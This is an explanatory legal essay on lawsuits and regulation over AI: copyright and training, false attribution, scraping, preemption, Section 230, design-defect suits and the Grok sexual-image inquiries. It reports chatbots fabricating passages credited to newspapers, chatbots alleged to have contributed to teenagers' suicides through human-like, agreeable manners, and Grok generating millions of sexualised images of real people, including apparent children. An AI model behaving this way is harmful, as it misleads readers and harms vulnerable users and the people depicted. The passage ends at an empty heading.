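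The ROSS case shows that copyright still works against a direct rival. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in court decisions. ROSS trained a competing search tool on material drawn from those headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected its fair use defence in February 2025, and the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. The Rio Times reported that the appeals judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, so they did not settle whether a company may train a chatbot on copyrighted works.

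Whether copyright reaches AI training was still undecided in the suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft that were pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The music industry filed a brief in that litigation because all its own American suits against AI companies depend on the same defence, Cooke reported in *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle* (2026).

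### Trademark claims over invented text

A chatbot may attribute to a newspaper something the newspaper never published. In October 2024 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued Perplexity, whose search engine answers questions in prose with links to sources. They alleged copying and also claimed that Perplexity violated the Lanham Act by putting their names on made-up passages. *The New York Times* made a similar claim when it sued Perplexity in December 2025.

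The publishers complain that Perplexity credits them with work that is not theirs, which is a fairly ordinary trademark claim. Readers who see a newspaper's name above a false story may well think that the newspaper wrote it. *Dastar* is not an obvious obstacle, because the publishers do not complain that someone took credit for their work.

In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the Dow Jones suit or move it out of New York, but she ruled only on whether it was in the right court. By the end of 2025 no judge had ruled on the merits of the trademark theory against Perplexity. The best indications come from other cases. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let a group of newspapers continue with trademark dilution claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. They alleged, among other things, that a chatbot credited *The Denver Post* with research suggesting that smoking could cure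 asthma. Dilution claims protect only famous marks, so they are of little use to a small local site. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed a false endorsement claim by visual artists whose names appeared on a list of styles that the image generator Midjourney could imitate.

A ruling that a false attribution claim may continue is a modest result, and even a final win would be an awkward substitute for payment. If a chatbot summarises an article accurately and names the right newspaper, it takes the publisher's readers, but the publisher has no false attribution claim. As chatbots become more reliable, this claim gets weaker, although publishers may lose more traffic.

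### Removed copyright notices

Some publishers cannot easily bring an ordinary copyright claim because they never registered their articles. Registering thousands of short web pages was slow and expensive until the Copyright Office introduced a group procedure for news sites in July 2024. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act does not require registration, so news sites sued OpenAI under it, alleging that its software removed authors' names and other copyright information when preparing articles for training.

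Two judges in the same Manhattan courthouse disagreed about whether news publishers can sue OpenAI over bylines missing from its training data. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet in November 2024. Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete injury, and she did not see how a missing byline in a private training file had hurt anyone. She also thought ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles. In her view, their real grievance was that OpenAI had used the articles without paying, and she left open whether some other law might cover that. Judge Jed Rakoff allowed *The Intercept* to pursue part of a similar claim against OpenAI. He thought the injury was close enough to the interference with property that copyright law has always recognised.

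McMahon was probably right about the motive, since few publishers would have sued over the bylines alone. But a claimant's motive does not usually decide whether a statute applies, and Congress set statutory damages for each violation, whether or not anyone later read the altered copy.

Fair use is a further difficulty because the claimant has to tie the removal to infringement. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found that Meta's training copies were fair use, so there was no infringement to hide, and he ruled for Meta on the notices as well. Publishers who use this law to avoid the fair use question may therefore still face it at the end of the case. Claimants in California have also faced a dispute over whether the altered text must be identical to the original. In a suit by programmers against GitHub and OpenAI, Judge Jon Tigar held that it must be, then allowed an immediate appeal on the point.

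### Contract and access claims against scrapers

Reddit, the discussion site, looks beyond copyright because its users own what they write. They give Reddit a non-exclusive licence, and the holder of such a licence cannot sue others for copying. Reddit earns money by licensing access to the posts, including to Google and OpenAI, and it wants other AI companies to pay as well.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to its computers, interference with its agreements with users, and unfair competition. Reddit's user agreement bars commercial use without permission. According to the complaint, Anthropic's software visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked its crawlers from the site. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright.

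In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that collect web data, this time in New York. It alleged that they bypassed Google's defences against automated access to take Reddit posts from its search results. As a test, Reddit had published a post that only Google's crawler could see, and its contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works, and anyone injured can sue, including a company that does not own the works. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act. Reddit's difficulty is that the defences belonged to Google, which shows its search results to anyone who searches.

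Neither of Reddit's suits had produced a ruling on the merits by the end of 2025, but older scraping cases suggest how they might fare. LinkedIn failed to stop the analytics company hiQ with a federal computer crime statute because an appeals court thought the statute probably did not cover pages open to everyone. LinkedIn later won on contract, since hiQ had agreed to its terms. Meta lost to the data company Bright Data in January 2024 because the judge read Meta's terms as governing only people who were using their accounts, and Meta could not show that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. A few months later X, formerly Twitter, lost a contract claim against the same company, partly because the judge found that the Copyright Act displaced it.

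A website therefore has the strongest contract claim when it puts its content behind a login and makes every visitor accept its terms. That suits a large platform with something to sell, but a news site that depends on search traffic cannot put its articles behind a login without losing readers. A contract claim also does not help the people who wrote the posts unless the platform shares the money with them.

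### The Gemini case in the European Union

Since 2019 EU law has given press publishers a right that American publishers lack, to control how internet services use their publications online. This right is separate from any copyright in the articles. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, used it to sue Google over its Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had trained the chatbot's models on its articles and reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court put four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. This is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court.

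The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the opinion that Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who gives the judges independent advice, delivered on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. On that reading, the special right for publishers would not cover training, though an owner of the copyright in the articles would not face that obstacle.

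Szpunar added that the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, generally permits training on protected works. The exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access, and owners can opt out. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar thinks lawful access rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. A European author whose book came from such a site could therefore argue that the exception doesn't cover the training copies themselves, an argument that goes further than Alsup's ruling on Anthropic's library. Szpunar described some of his views on these hypothetical questions as provisional.

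His main advice concerned retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current web pages while preparing an answer. Publishers own the wording of their articles but not the news in them. He therefore made infringement of the reproduction right depend on two things:

- whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall
- whether the answer only reports the facts, or recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs the original

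Systematic reuse of this recognisable kind would generally also infringe the publisher's right to make its publication available to the public. Google would be liable if such reuse were inherent in its business model or if it had failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

This gives publishers a real but limited claim. A summary can fully satisfy a reader without borrowing any wording, and on this test Google would probably not have to pay for it. Evidence may also be hard to get. Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that such systems cannot completely rule out reproducing memorised text, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) wrote that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI.

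The Court often follows its advocates general but does not have to. It has not yet ruled, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation. Once the Court rules, the Hungarian court will have to apply the answer to Like Company's articles.

### Competition claims over AI search summaries

A right to refuse does little for a publisher that cannot realistically use it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but according to Schrepel, no competition authority has found that they can.

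Publishers have made a similar argument in competition complaints about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google collects pages for these summaries with the same crawler it uses for search. A publisher that blocks the crawler disappears from Google's search results, and one that forbids excerpts loses the snippets that lead people to click. Google lets publishers opt out of having their content used to train its Gemini models, but at the time of the complaints that setting did not apply to the summaries.

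Chegg, an online study service, sued Google in Washington in February 2025, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued that September. They argue that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply content for a product that replaces them. They are helped by Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Penske said that about a fifth of the Google results linking to its sites carried an AI summary, and that its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third from its peak.

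A claimant under competition law doesn't have to show that Google copied protected wording, so a summary made entirely of facts can still be evidence. Competition law is therefore the closest match to the harm publishers describe. But they have to prove that Google's conduct harmed competition, and competition law normally encourages products that win customers from rivals by being more convenient. Google says its summaries make search more useful and send people to a wider range of sites. At the end of 2025, neither American suit had reached a ruling on the merits.

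Regulators can act without waiting for those suits. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews while still appearing in search. Such a requirement would give publishers the choice that Szpunar assumed they had when he wrote his opinion. Whether they could then get Google to pay would depend on how many kept their content out, because Google can usually find the same news on another site.

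## What stops a claimant from refiling a failed claim under another law?

AI companies often answer a contract, trademark or publicity claim by arguing that the claimant has relabelled a complaint about copying or speech. In US law, that argument can succeed under section 301 of the Copyright Act, the Supreme Court's *Dastar* decision, Section 230 or the First Amendment. Claim preclusion stops only a second suit after a final judgment, but any of these four limits can defeat a claim in the first suit, so a claimant does not avoid them by pleading every claim at once.

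### Copyright preemption and the extra element

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. A court asks whether the claim concerns the kind of material copyright deals with, such as text, pictures or recordings, and then whether the state law gives the claimant rights equivalent to a copyright owner's rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform or display a work. The claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. Requiring proof that the defendant acted knowingly is not enough, because the claim would still be about copying.

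Under this test, a claimant can lose under copyright law because the material is unprotected, and then lose under state law because the claim is too similar to a copyright claim. Copyright does not protect ideas, for example, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2011 that ideas fall within copyright's subject matter for preemption purposes once someone has written them down.

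The Ninth Circuit has ruled both ways on whether copyright law preempts publicity claims. In 2001 it let a group of surfers sue Abercrombie & Fitch, which had put an old photograph of them in its catalogue and sold shirts like the ones they wore. Buying the photograph did not entitle the company to use the men to sell clothes. In 2006 the court ruled against the singer Debra Laws, who objected to the use of her voice in a Jennifer Lopez song. Sony had licensed Laws's recording for the song, and her voice was heard only as part of that recording, which the copyright owner was free to license. A voice clone that speaks new sentences is closer to the surfers' case, which fits Judge Oetken's ruling that the New York publicity claim against Lovo was not preempted.

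Appeals courts disagree about when copyright law blocks a contract claim. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, enforced the licence terms on a telephone-directory CD, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, was less willing to allow such claims in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius sued Google. Genius had detected its lyrics in Google's search results by hiding a pattern of two apostrophe styles in them, but it lost because the court saw its terms of use as little more than a promise not to copy.

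Reddit's two suits over scraping show how unpredictable the test is. Anthropic argued that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's state claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed on every claim and sent the case back to California state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* explains that she found Reddit's ban on commercial scraping imposed duties that copyright does not. The extra element in the unjust enrichment and trespass claims was the allegation that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026). The extra element in the claim that Anthropic had interfered with Reddit's agreements with its users was Reddit's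 duty to protect their privacy.

In Reddit's other suit, over posts taken from Google's search results, the court dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court considered unauthorised copying the core of both claims and did not think that bypassing Google's defences changed their nature. Reddit therefore got opposite results on unjust enrichment in two suits with similar allegations under the same federal statute. The phrase "qualitatively different" leaves judges to decide whether getting past a barrier is a separate wrong or just a way of copying.

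Reddit's win over Anthropic may also be less final than it looks. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* explained that complete preemption is a ground for moving a case into federal court, while ordinary preemption is a defence on the merits. Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case, so Anthropic may be able to raise ordinary preemption again in state court. Even so, Reddit did better than most earlier claimants. Authors Alliance's *The AI Copyright Hype* found that by September 2024 judges had largely dismissed the state-law claims in AI copyright suits as preempted.

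### The artists who moved from publicity rights to trademark

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Besides copyright infringement, they alleged that letting users request pictures "in the style of" a named artist violated their publicity rights and was unfair competition. Stability AI's *Motion to Dismiss* (2023) argued that section 301 displaced both state-law claims.

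Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case that October, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023). McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims for good because they had not registered their pictures, so the other laws mattered most to them. The publicity claims, which by then relied on the artists' names instead of their styles, failed because the artists had not alleged facts showing that any company used their names in advertising. The artists had also admitted in their complaint that the software's pictures were unlikely to closely match any training image, which made it hard to see why a viewer would think the artists had made them.

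Orrick dismissed the publicity claims without relying on preemption, but he wrote in a footnote that the companies had made "a strong showing of preemption" against any claim based on artistic style. A claim limited to the artists' names might survive, but he put off that question until they amended the complaint. He did hold that Section 301 preempted the unfair competition claim to the extent it relied on copyright infringement. He dismissed the rest of that claim because the artists had not explained how anyone would be deceived, and he let them amend it.

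The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* did not refile their publicity claims. Instead, five of them, including some who had joined the suit later, sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces only state law, so it does not bar a federal trademark claim. In August 2024, Judge Orrick allowed both of their theories to continue. The first was false endorsement, based on a list of about 4,700 artists that Midjourney's chief executive had promoted. The second was trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognize who made a product. The artists argued that CLIP, a component that links words to images, acted as a database of each artist's look.

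The trade dress claim comes close to claiming ownership of a style. Midjourney objected that the artists wanted a monopoly on things like simple, cartoony drawings. Orrick agreed that nobody can own those, and acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have almost uniformly refused trademark protection for an artist's style. But he thought evidence was needed to assess the combination of visual elements, artists' names and the CLIP component. In the same ruling, he dismissed a new unjust enrichment claim as preempted because the artists had based it on the use of their works in training.

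The case has no trial date. On 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued, Judge Orrick will hear arguments on summary judgment and on whether they can represent a class, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The remaining claims are copyright claims against all four companies (the artists later added Runway) and Lanham Act claims against Midjourney. In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists estimate that the proposed class has millions of members.

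### Dastar and "mutant copyright law"

A claimant who moves to the Lanham Act has to deal with *Dastar*. Twentieth Century Fox had the rights to a 1949 television series based on Dwight Eisenhower's war memoir, but it let the copyright in the series lapse in 1977. In 1995 Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut them to about half the length, added new titles and sold the result as its own work. Fox argued that by leaving out any credit, Dastar had misrepresented the origin of its goods. Lawyers call this reverse passing off, in which a seller presents someone else's product as its own.

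The Supreme Court ruled for Dastar. In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp.*, Scalia (2003) explained that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical items on sale, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had made the tapes, so it was their origin. Scalia wrote that a broader reading would create "a species of mutant copyright law" that restricted works whose copyright had expired. It would also require sellers to trace every contributor to a work, and he noted that Fox had not shot the series' war footage itself.

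The Court left other claims open. If Dastar had advertised its videos as quite different from the old series, Fox might have had a false advertising claim. Fox's failed claim had looked like a weaker substitute for copyright, but Fox still had a copyright argument based on Eisenhower's book, whose publisher had renewed the copyright, and it eventually won on that.

An artist whose work is used in a training set without credit has a complaint much like Fox's, and *Dastar* probably bars it. The claim is different when an AI company puts the claimant's name on its own output. In April 2026, Thompson (2026) allowed Getty's American claim over distorted watermarks to continue on that basis in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. She contrasted it with a 2017 Ninth Circuit ruling against a maker of karaoke tracks, which had complained that a rival duplicated its tracks but had not shown that customers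 were confused about who made the goods. Getty, however, alleged that viewers would connect it with Stability's pictures.

Thompson describes passing off as distributing one's own work without attributing it to the claimant, when the wrong is attributing it to the claimant. The slip probably doesn't affect the result, because Getty's allegations fit the usual definition. She also let Getty's claim under California's unfair competition law continue, because the alleged misrepresentation supplied the extra element that section 301 requires.

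### Section 230 and the exception for intellectual property

Section 230 can defeat many state claims at once, including defamation, negligence and privacy claims. A claim normally fails if the defendant runs an online service, the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and someone else supplied that information. However, Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", so copyright and trademark claims fall outside it.

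The appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state publicity rights. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Perfect 10, a publisher of nude photographs that had acquired its models' publicity rights. Perfect 10 had sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites with stolen pictures. The judges read "intellectual property" as federal intellectual property, because online services would otherwise face different rules in each state. In 2021 the Third Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Karen Hepp, a television newsreader, had found a convenience-store security photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority let her sue Facebook under Pennsylvania law because the exception does not include the word "federal".

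The Third Circuit's reading is closer to the text, but many large technology companies are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's reading applies. A person in Hepp's position therefore has good reason to sue in Pennsylvania if a court there has authority over the company.

The disagreement matters for generative AI only if a model's output counts as information supplied by someone else. The statute defines the supplier as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this definition to Roommates.com, which made users state their sex and sexual orientation and used their answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped develop that content and could be liable for it under housing discrimination law, but that it was immune for what users wrote in an open comment box.

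An AI company can argue that its model works more like the comment box, because the user decides what to ask for and the model draws on text that other people wrote, much as a search engine does. But a model usually writes sentences that neither the user nor any website supplied, and the developer chose how to train it. At a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material and so would not be protected. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it does not cover generative AI. These opinions are credible but do not bind any court.

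Section 230 immunity may depend on the product. A company whose chatbot quotes a defamatory web page word for word has a better case for immunity than one whose chatbot invents an accusation. In May 2025 OpenAI defeated a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, but the Georgia judge decided it on ordinary defamation principles and left the immunity question open. The suits over Grok's sexual images raise that question again, because a user asks for the picture but the company's own software makes it.

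### The First Amendment and election deepfakes

If a model's words count as the company's own speech, the company loses the protection of Section 230 but has a more plausible First Amendment defense, which limits private lawsuits as well as regulation. In 1988 the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to a lawsuit by the preacher Jerry Falwell over a crude parody of him in *Hustler* magazine. The jury had rejected his libel claim because no reader would take the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Court unanimously overturned the award. A public figure who sues over such a publication must prove that it contains a knowingly or recklessly false statement of fact, whichever law he uses. Some other claims survive the First Amendment. In 1977 the Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, because the broadcast threatened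 his ability to charge people to watch it.

State laws against election deepfakes are hard to write because a law that restricts speech for its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the restriction is no wider than necessary. In 2024 California passed one law allowing suits over deceptive AI-altered election material and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody campaign advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both.

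Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law allowing suits that October, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law covered material likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects even if it defamed nobody. It also required a label on parody that would have been too large to fit on Kohls's video. Mendez thought counter-speech and existing claims such as defamation would harm free expression less. He struck the law down in August 2025. The same month, he held that Section 230 displaced the platform law because that law made companies responsible for what their users posted.

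Kohls did less well in Minnesota, which has made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend that law, without ruling on whether it is constitutional. The judge found that Kohls lacked standing because nobody would reasonably mistake his labelled parodies for real footage, and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

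Mendez's reasoning is less of a threat to claims by private individuals. An AI company has a much weaker free speech interest in selling a clone of Linnea Sage's voice than voters have in mocking a candidate. A claimant is also safer with a narrow, established claim than with one under a new statute aimed at deception in general.

### How a design defect claim avoids Section 230

Publicity claims help only people whose identity a company has used. For someone injured by an online service, the main way around Section 230 is a design defect claim, which argues under product liability law that the service's design made it unreasonably dangerous. A claimant normally builds this claim in four steps.

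1. Identify a feature that the company built, such as a weak age check or a reward for constant use.
2. Show that the feature made the product unreasonably dangerous, usually by pointing to a safer design that the company could have adopted.
3. Show that the company could have adopted that design without monitoring, removing or changing what other people post.
4. Prove that the feature caused the injury.

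The third step takes the claim outside Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys killed in a high-speed car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat filter that let users record their speed on a photograph. They alleged that teenagers believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, not as a publisher. Snap could have removed the filter without altering users' messages, and it had created the filter itself.

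The claim fails when the safer design amounts to policing content. In February 2025 the same court dismissed a suit by a man who had used the dating app Grindr at fifteen and been raped by adults he met there. He called the app defective because it matched children with adults. The judges reasoned that Grindr could prevent those matches only by controlling communications between users, which is a publisher's job. This reasoning is open to criticism because an effective age check would have kept him off the app without anyone reading a message.

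### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, as well as the company's founders and Google. She alleged that the app did not properly check users' ages, gave them no adequate way to report problems, could not exclude indecent content, and presented its characters as real people, including a supposed psychotherapist.

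In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's suit. The defendants argued that an app that supplies words is a service or a form of expression, and that product liability law does not cover ideas. Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also allowed the claims against Google to continue, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had supplied components of the product. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

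The company also relied on the First Amendment. Conway accepted that it could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, noting that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The defendants remained free to raise the argument again with evidence.

The defendants did not seek dismissal under Section 230, so the court did not decide whether it protects chatbots, although some commentary treats the case as a ruling that it does not. No jury heard the defect claim either. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Google and Character Technologies, and Character Technologies declared bankruptcy that October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

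### What the social media cases add

The most detailed rulings on this kind of claim come from suits by families and school districts against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in California, considered each alleged defect separately, refusing to accept or reject the product claims as a whole.

| Section 230 blocked claims over | Claims could continue over |
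|---|---|
| No default limit on the length of sessions | No tool for users to limit their own time |
| Feeds with no beginning or end | Weak parental controls |
| Recommending children's accounts to adults | Weak age checks |
| Algorithms that choose posts to prolong use | Accounts that are difficult to delete |

Some of these distinctions are very fine. A time limit that users set themselves seems to restrict what they see no less than one the company sets by default. But lawyers can tell from her method which defects to plead, and a company can't defeat a whole case because one alleged defect concerns content.

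The first verdicts came in March 2026. In a state court in Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Her claim went to the jury as negligence because Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected strict product liability in 2023 but let the families argue that the companies had designed their platforms carelessly. Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other people posted. They found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a suit the state's attorney general brought under its consumer law.

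The K.G.M. verdict is good evidence that jurors can follow an instruction to judge features separately from posts. It is weaker evidence that the legal theory is sound, because jurors apply the law as the judge explains it, and appeals courts decide whether the judge was right.

### Does the claim only relabel a complaint about speech?

Critics say that a claim about a product's design can really be a claim about its content. They argue that the harm from an endless feed depends on what the feed contains, since nobody would become addicted to blank pages. The objection is stronger for chatbots, which affect users mainly through words. If the safer design is a chatbot that says different things, a court that requires it is regulating speech. In July 2025 a New York appeals court accepted an argument of this kind by three votes to two, dismissing claims that social media companies had designed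 addictive products that radicalised the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket.

Courts have also long refused to treat the contents of books as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two mushroom pickers who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The judges feared that liability for ideas would discourage authors and publishers.

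Defenders reply that the claimant in *Lemmon* would have had the same complaint if every Snapchat message had been harmless, and that a company can check ages or alert parents without changing what its chatbot says. This is convincing for features of that sort, but less so when the alleged defect is the chatbot's personality. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over features that included ChatGPT's human-like manner and its tendency to agree with users, both of which are hard to describe without describing its words.

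For those defects, the claimant needs a different argument. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products after inaccurate ones led to plane crashes. It compared a chart to a compass, which is a technical tool, and a book to instructions for using a compass. Teenagers consulted Character.AI's chatbots about self-harm, and the chatbots also played characters in stories. A chatbot is arguably more like the chart in the first role, though it looks more like the book in the second.

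Limiting the claim to features unrelated to the chatbot's words also makes causation harder to prove. When Sewell Setzer used Character.AI, it accepted American users aged thirteen and over, so even a perfect age check would have let him in. Garcia would have had to show that the company should have set a higher age limit, or that some other change, such as an alert to his parents, would have saved him.

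## What did regulators and victims do when the first law did not cover Grok's sexual images?

Causation is easier to prove when the harm is a picture made by the company's own software. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In December 2025 and January 2026, Grok turned ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images and posted them from its own X account. Even so, the British law that looked most suitable covered only some of the images, and American victims had to base their claims on many different laws.

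### What happened, and how many images Grok made

From December 2024, premium subscribers could tag Grok on X and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result as a reply. X opened the feature to everyone a year later, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a joke picture that Grok had made of him. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January 2026. About a week later, it said users could no longer ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that these limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

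*The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Its reporters took 525,000 images from the first week of January, used one AI model to find those containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

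The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, analysed a random sample of 20,000 images posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

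The two estimates are compatible, since the newspaper counted only women. The newspaper's figure is a useful check on the Center's because the Center was not a neutral party. Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on X. The figure for children is the least certain. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would widen it.

Neither figure is a count of illegal images. The Center included images of people in underwear or swimwear, which many intimate-image laws do not cover, and it classified the finished pictures without establishing who had consented to them. A regulator or court would have to sort the images by stricter definitions.

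### Why the UK's online safety law stopped at the Grok app

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 3 February it explained why it was investigating X but not xAI. The Online Safety Act regulates three kinds of service: those where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom derived three tests from this. A chatbot is entirely outside the Act if:

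1. people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
2. it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them
3. it cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot that fails one of these tests comes under the Act, but only for the content that brought it in. If Grok posts an altered picture of a woman on X, where other users can see it, X must assess the risk of such images, take proportionate steps to keep them off the site and remove them quickly. If somebody makes the same picture in the Grok app and doesn't share it, the Act imposes no duty concerning its creation. If the picture is pornographic, xAI must use effective age checks to protect children from seeing it, but these don't protect the woman in it. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over those checks.

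The criminal law had a similar gap. In January it was already an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI, and to possess a sexual image of a child, real or artificial. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, became an offence only on 6 February. A user who made such an image in the app in January and showed it to nobody was therefore covered by neither the Online Safety Act nor the new offence.

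### The data protection inquiry, and where the two cases stand

Data protection law governs how companies use personal data, so a company can breach it without publishing anything. On the day of Ofcom's statement, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), which enforces UK data protection law, opened investigations into both X and xAI. It is examining whether they used people's data lawfully, fairly and transparently in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The inquiry covers the standalone app as well as Grok on X. The law firm Macfarlanes called this arguably the more straightforward of the two regulatory paths.

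The ICO had asked both companies for urgent information by 7 January, four weeks before Ofcom explained the limits of its powers, so it was probably not acting only because of those limits. Still, its inquiry can cover the private creation of images, unlike Ofcom's. The ICO's maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with Ofcom's 10%. The ICO said at the outset that it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of an infringement, and it has not announced a result.

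Ofcom's investigation is also still open. In February and March, its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that staff had found a fault in X's age checks that let unverified accounts see pornography under certain conditions. X corrected the fault, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the child-protection duties without making findings on them. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional decision telling X which duties it thinks the company broke. It planned a further update before the end of the year.

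Nine months of investigation had produced one definite change, to a fault that Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X had restricted Grok's image editing within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, but public anger, the threat of enforcement and pressure from several governments all came in the same fortnight. The quick response is therefore weak evidence that any one law was powerful.

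### What other countries' regulators did

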